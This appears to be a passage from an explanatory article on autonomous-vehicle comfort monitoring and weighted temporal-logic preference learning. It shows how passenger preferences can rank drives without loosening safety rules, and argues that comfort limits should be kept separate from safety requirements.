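A monitor has to assess comfort in real time, usually without asking the passenger. Van Elburg and colleagues' acceleration-based model, for example, predicted their participants' comfort with an average error of 1.33 points on a scale where 5 is borderline. If these errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 1.7, and when the model predicts a 6, the true rating is below 5 about 27% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, the monitor would have to react to any prediction below 7.7, so it would often slow the car for passengers who were comfortable.

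Participants' comfort dropped as the car approached the stop and generally rose again once it had stopped successfully. A monitor that averages over the whole drive could therefore miss the drop, and one that reacts a few seconds late would intervene after the problem had passed.

The intervention itself can cause discomfort. *Safety with Agency* (2025) studies a safety filter for motorsport, which corrects a human driver's commands when necessary. It gives the example of lane-keeping systems that reduce lane departures but can make the car bounce from one lane marking to the other. The study therefore measures comfort separately from safety, using jerk and the size of changes between consecutive commands.

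### Writing the rules in temporal logic

In all these uses, a single φ can let a very smooth drive make up for failing to stop at a stop sign. One way to prevent this is signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about how measurements change over time, such as "always stay at least two metres from a pedestrian" or "stop within the next five seconds".

A drive's score under such a rule, called its robustness, is the margin by which the drive meets the rule. The score is negative if the drive breaks the rule. For a rule that must always hold, the score is the smallest margin at any moment of the drive. When several rules must all hold, the overall score is the smallest of the scores for each rule.

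*A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) adds preferences by multiplying each rule's score by a positive weight, learned from comparisons between safe drives. Because a positive weight never changes a score's sign, a drive that breaks a rule has a negative total score under any weights and can never outrank one that follows every rule. In the paper's example, a driver prefers a rolling stop at a stop sign, which is illegal. The weights can adapt how the car stops but cannot remove the requirement to stop.

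The invented example below has two rules, a minimum distance to a pedestrian and a speed limit. The margins are in metres and metres per second.

| Drive | Distance margin | Speed margin | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| R | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| S | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |

Equal weights favour Q. A passenger who prefers P because it stays further from the pedestrian can have weights of 1 for distance and 4 for speed. R and S still score below both safe drives.

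But the new weights also reverse the order of the two violations, ranking R, which comes a metre too close to the pedestrian, above S, which is slightly too fast. Any weights that rank P above Q do the same, because the speed weight must be more than twice the distance weight. A small weight makes a rule more important while the car keeps it and less important once the car breaks it. If every available action broke some rule, a car using these weights could therefore come too close to the pedestrian, even though the passenger cares most about that distance. The manufacturer should decide separately which rules the car may break in an emergency.

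Karagulle and colleagues ran a pilot study with eight people, using simulations of a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. Their weighted rules captured the participants' preferences about as well as existing methods did, but the existing methods usually led to unsafe selections and the weighted rules did not. Because the sample was small, the study is better evidence for the logic of the approach than for how well it fits passengers in general.

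The early versions searched for weights by random sampling or repeated small improvements, which can miss the best ones. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) find weights that agree with as many of the comparisons as possible. They first remove the parts of a formula that cannot affect a given drive's score, then take logarithms to turn products of weights into sums, which standard optimisation programs can handle. They tested the method on robot navigation and Formula 1 race data.

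The rules can also limit which preferences the weights can express. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two rules and four drives whose margins are (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). The weights can produce only seven of the 24 possible rankings of these drives. None of the seven puts the two extreme drives in the top two places, so the weights could not represent a passenger who prefers those two, however many comparisons the passenger made.

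One solution is to join the formula to a copy of itself with "or" and give the copy its own weights. The same drives pass as before, but all 24 rankings become possible. A manufacturer can therefore make the preference model more flexible without loosening the safety rules.

### Keeping comfort limits apart from safety requirements

The temporal-logic methods take their limits from rules set by engineers or legislators, and use people's preferences only to rank the drives that comply. For safety requirements, this is better than learning φ and τ from ratings.

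Passengers can report whether a ride felt safe, but they can't see a worn brake or a blocked sensor, and they may feel comfortable at a distance that leaves no time to stop. Karagulle and colleagues warn that methods that assume people prefer safe options can be dangerous, even fatal, when people cannot judge safety reliably.

Ratings are also far too few to check limits on rare events. Suppose a requirement allows at most one serious crash per 10 million kilometres. By the same calculation as for the 299 trials, a system would have to drive about 30 million kilometres without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that it meets the requirement. A comfort survey of a few hundred rides provides almost no evidence of this.

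Comfort should therefore have its own limit, which applies only to drives that already meet the safety requirements. The car must be able to exceed the comfort limit in an emergency, because otherwise the limit would count against braking for the child. When a single measurement affects both comfort and safety, such as the distance to the car in front, the manufacturer can use the stricter limit, so that ratings can only make the car more cautious. For example, if safety requires 20 metres, the limit stays at 20 when passengers would accept 15, but it can rise to 30 if passengers want that and the longer gap creates no new danger.

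Discomfort can still create danger. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), one expert warns that anxious passengers may override the automated system or switch it off. A car that meets every distance rule but frightens its passengers could then end up controlled by someone who wasn't watching the road. The manufacturer can check for this by counting how often passengers take over and seeing whether the rate falls once the comfort limit is in force.
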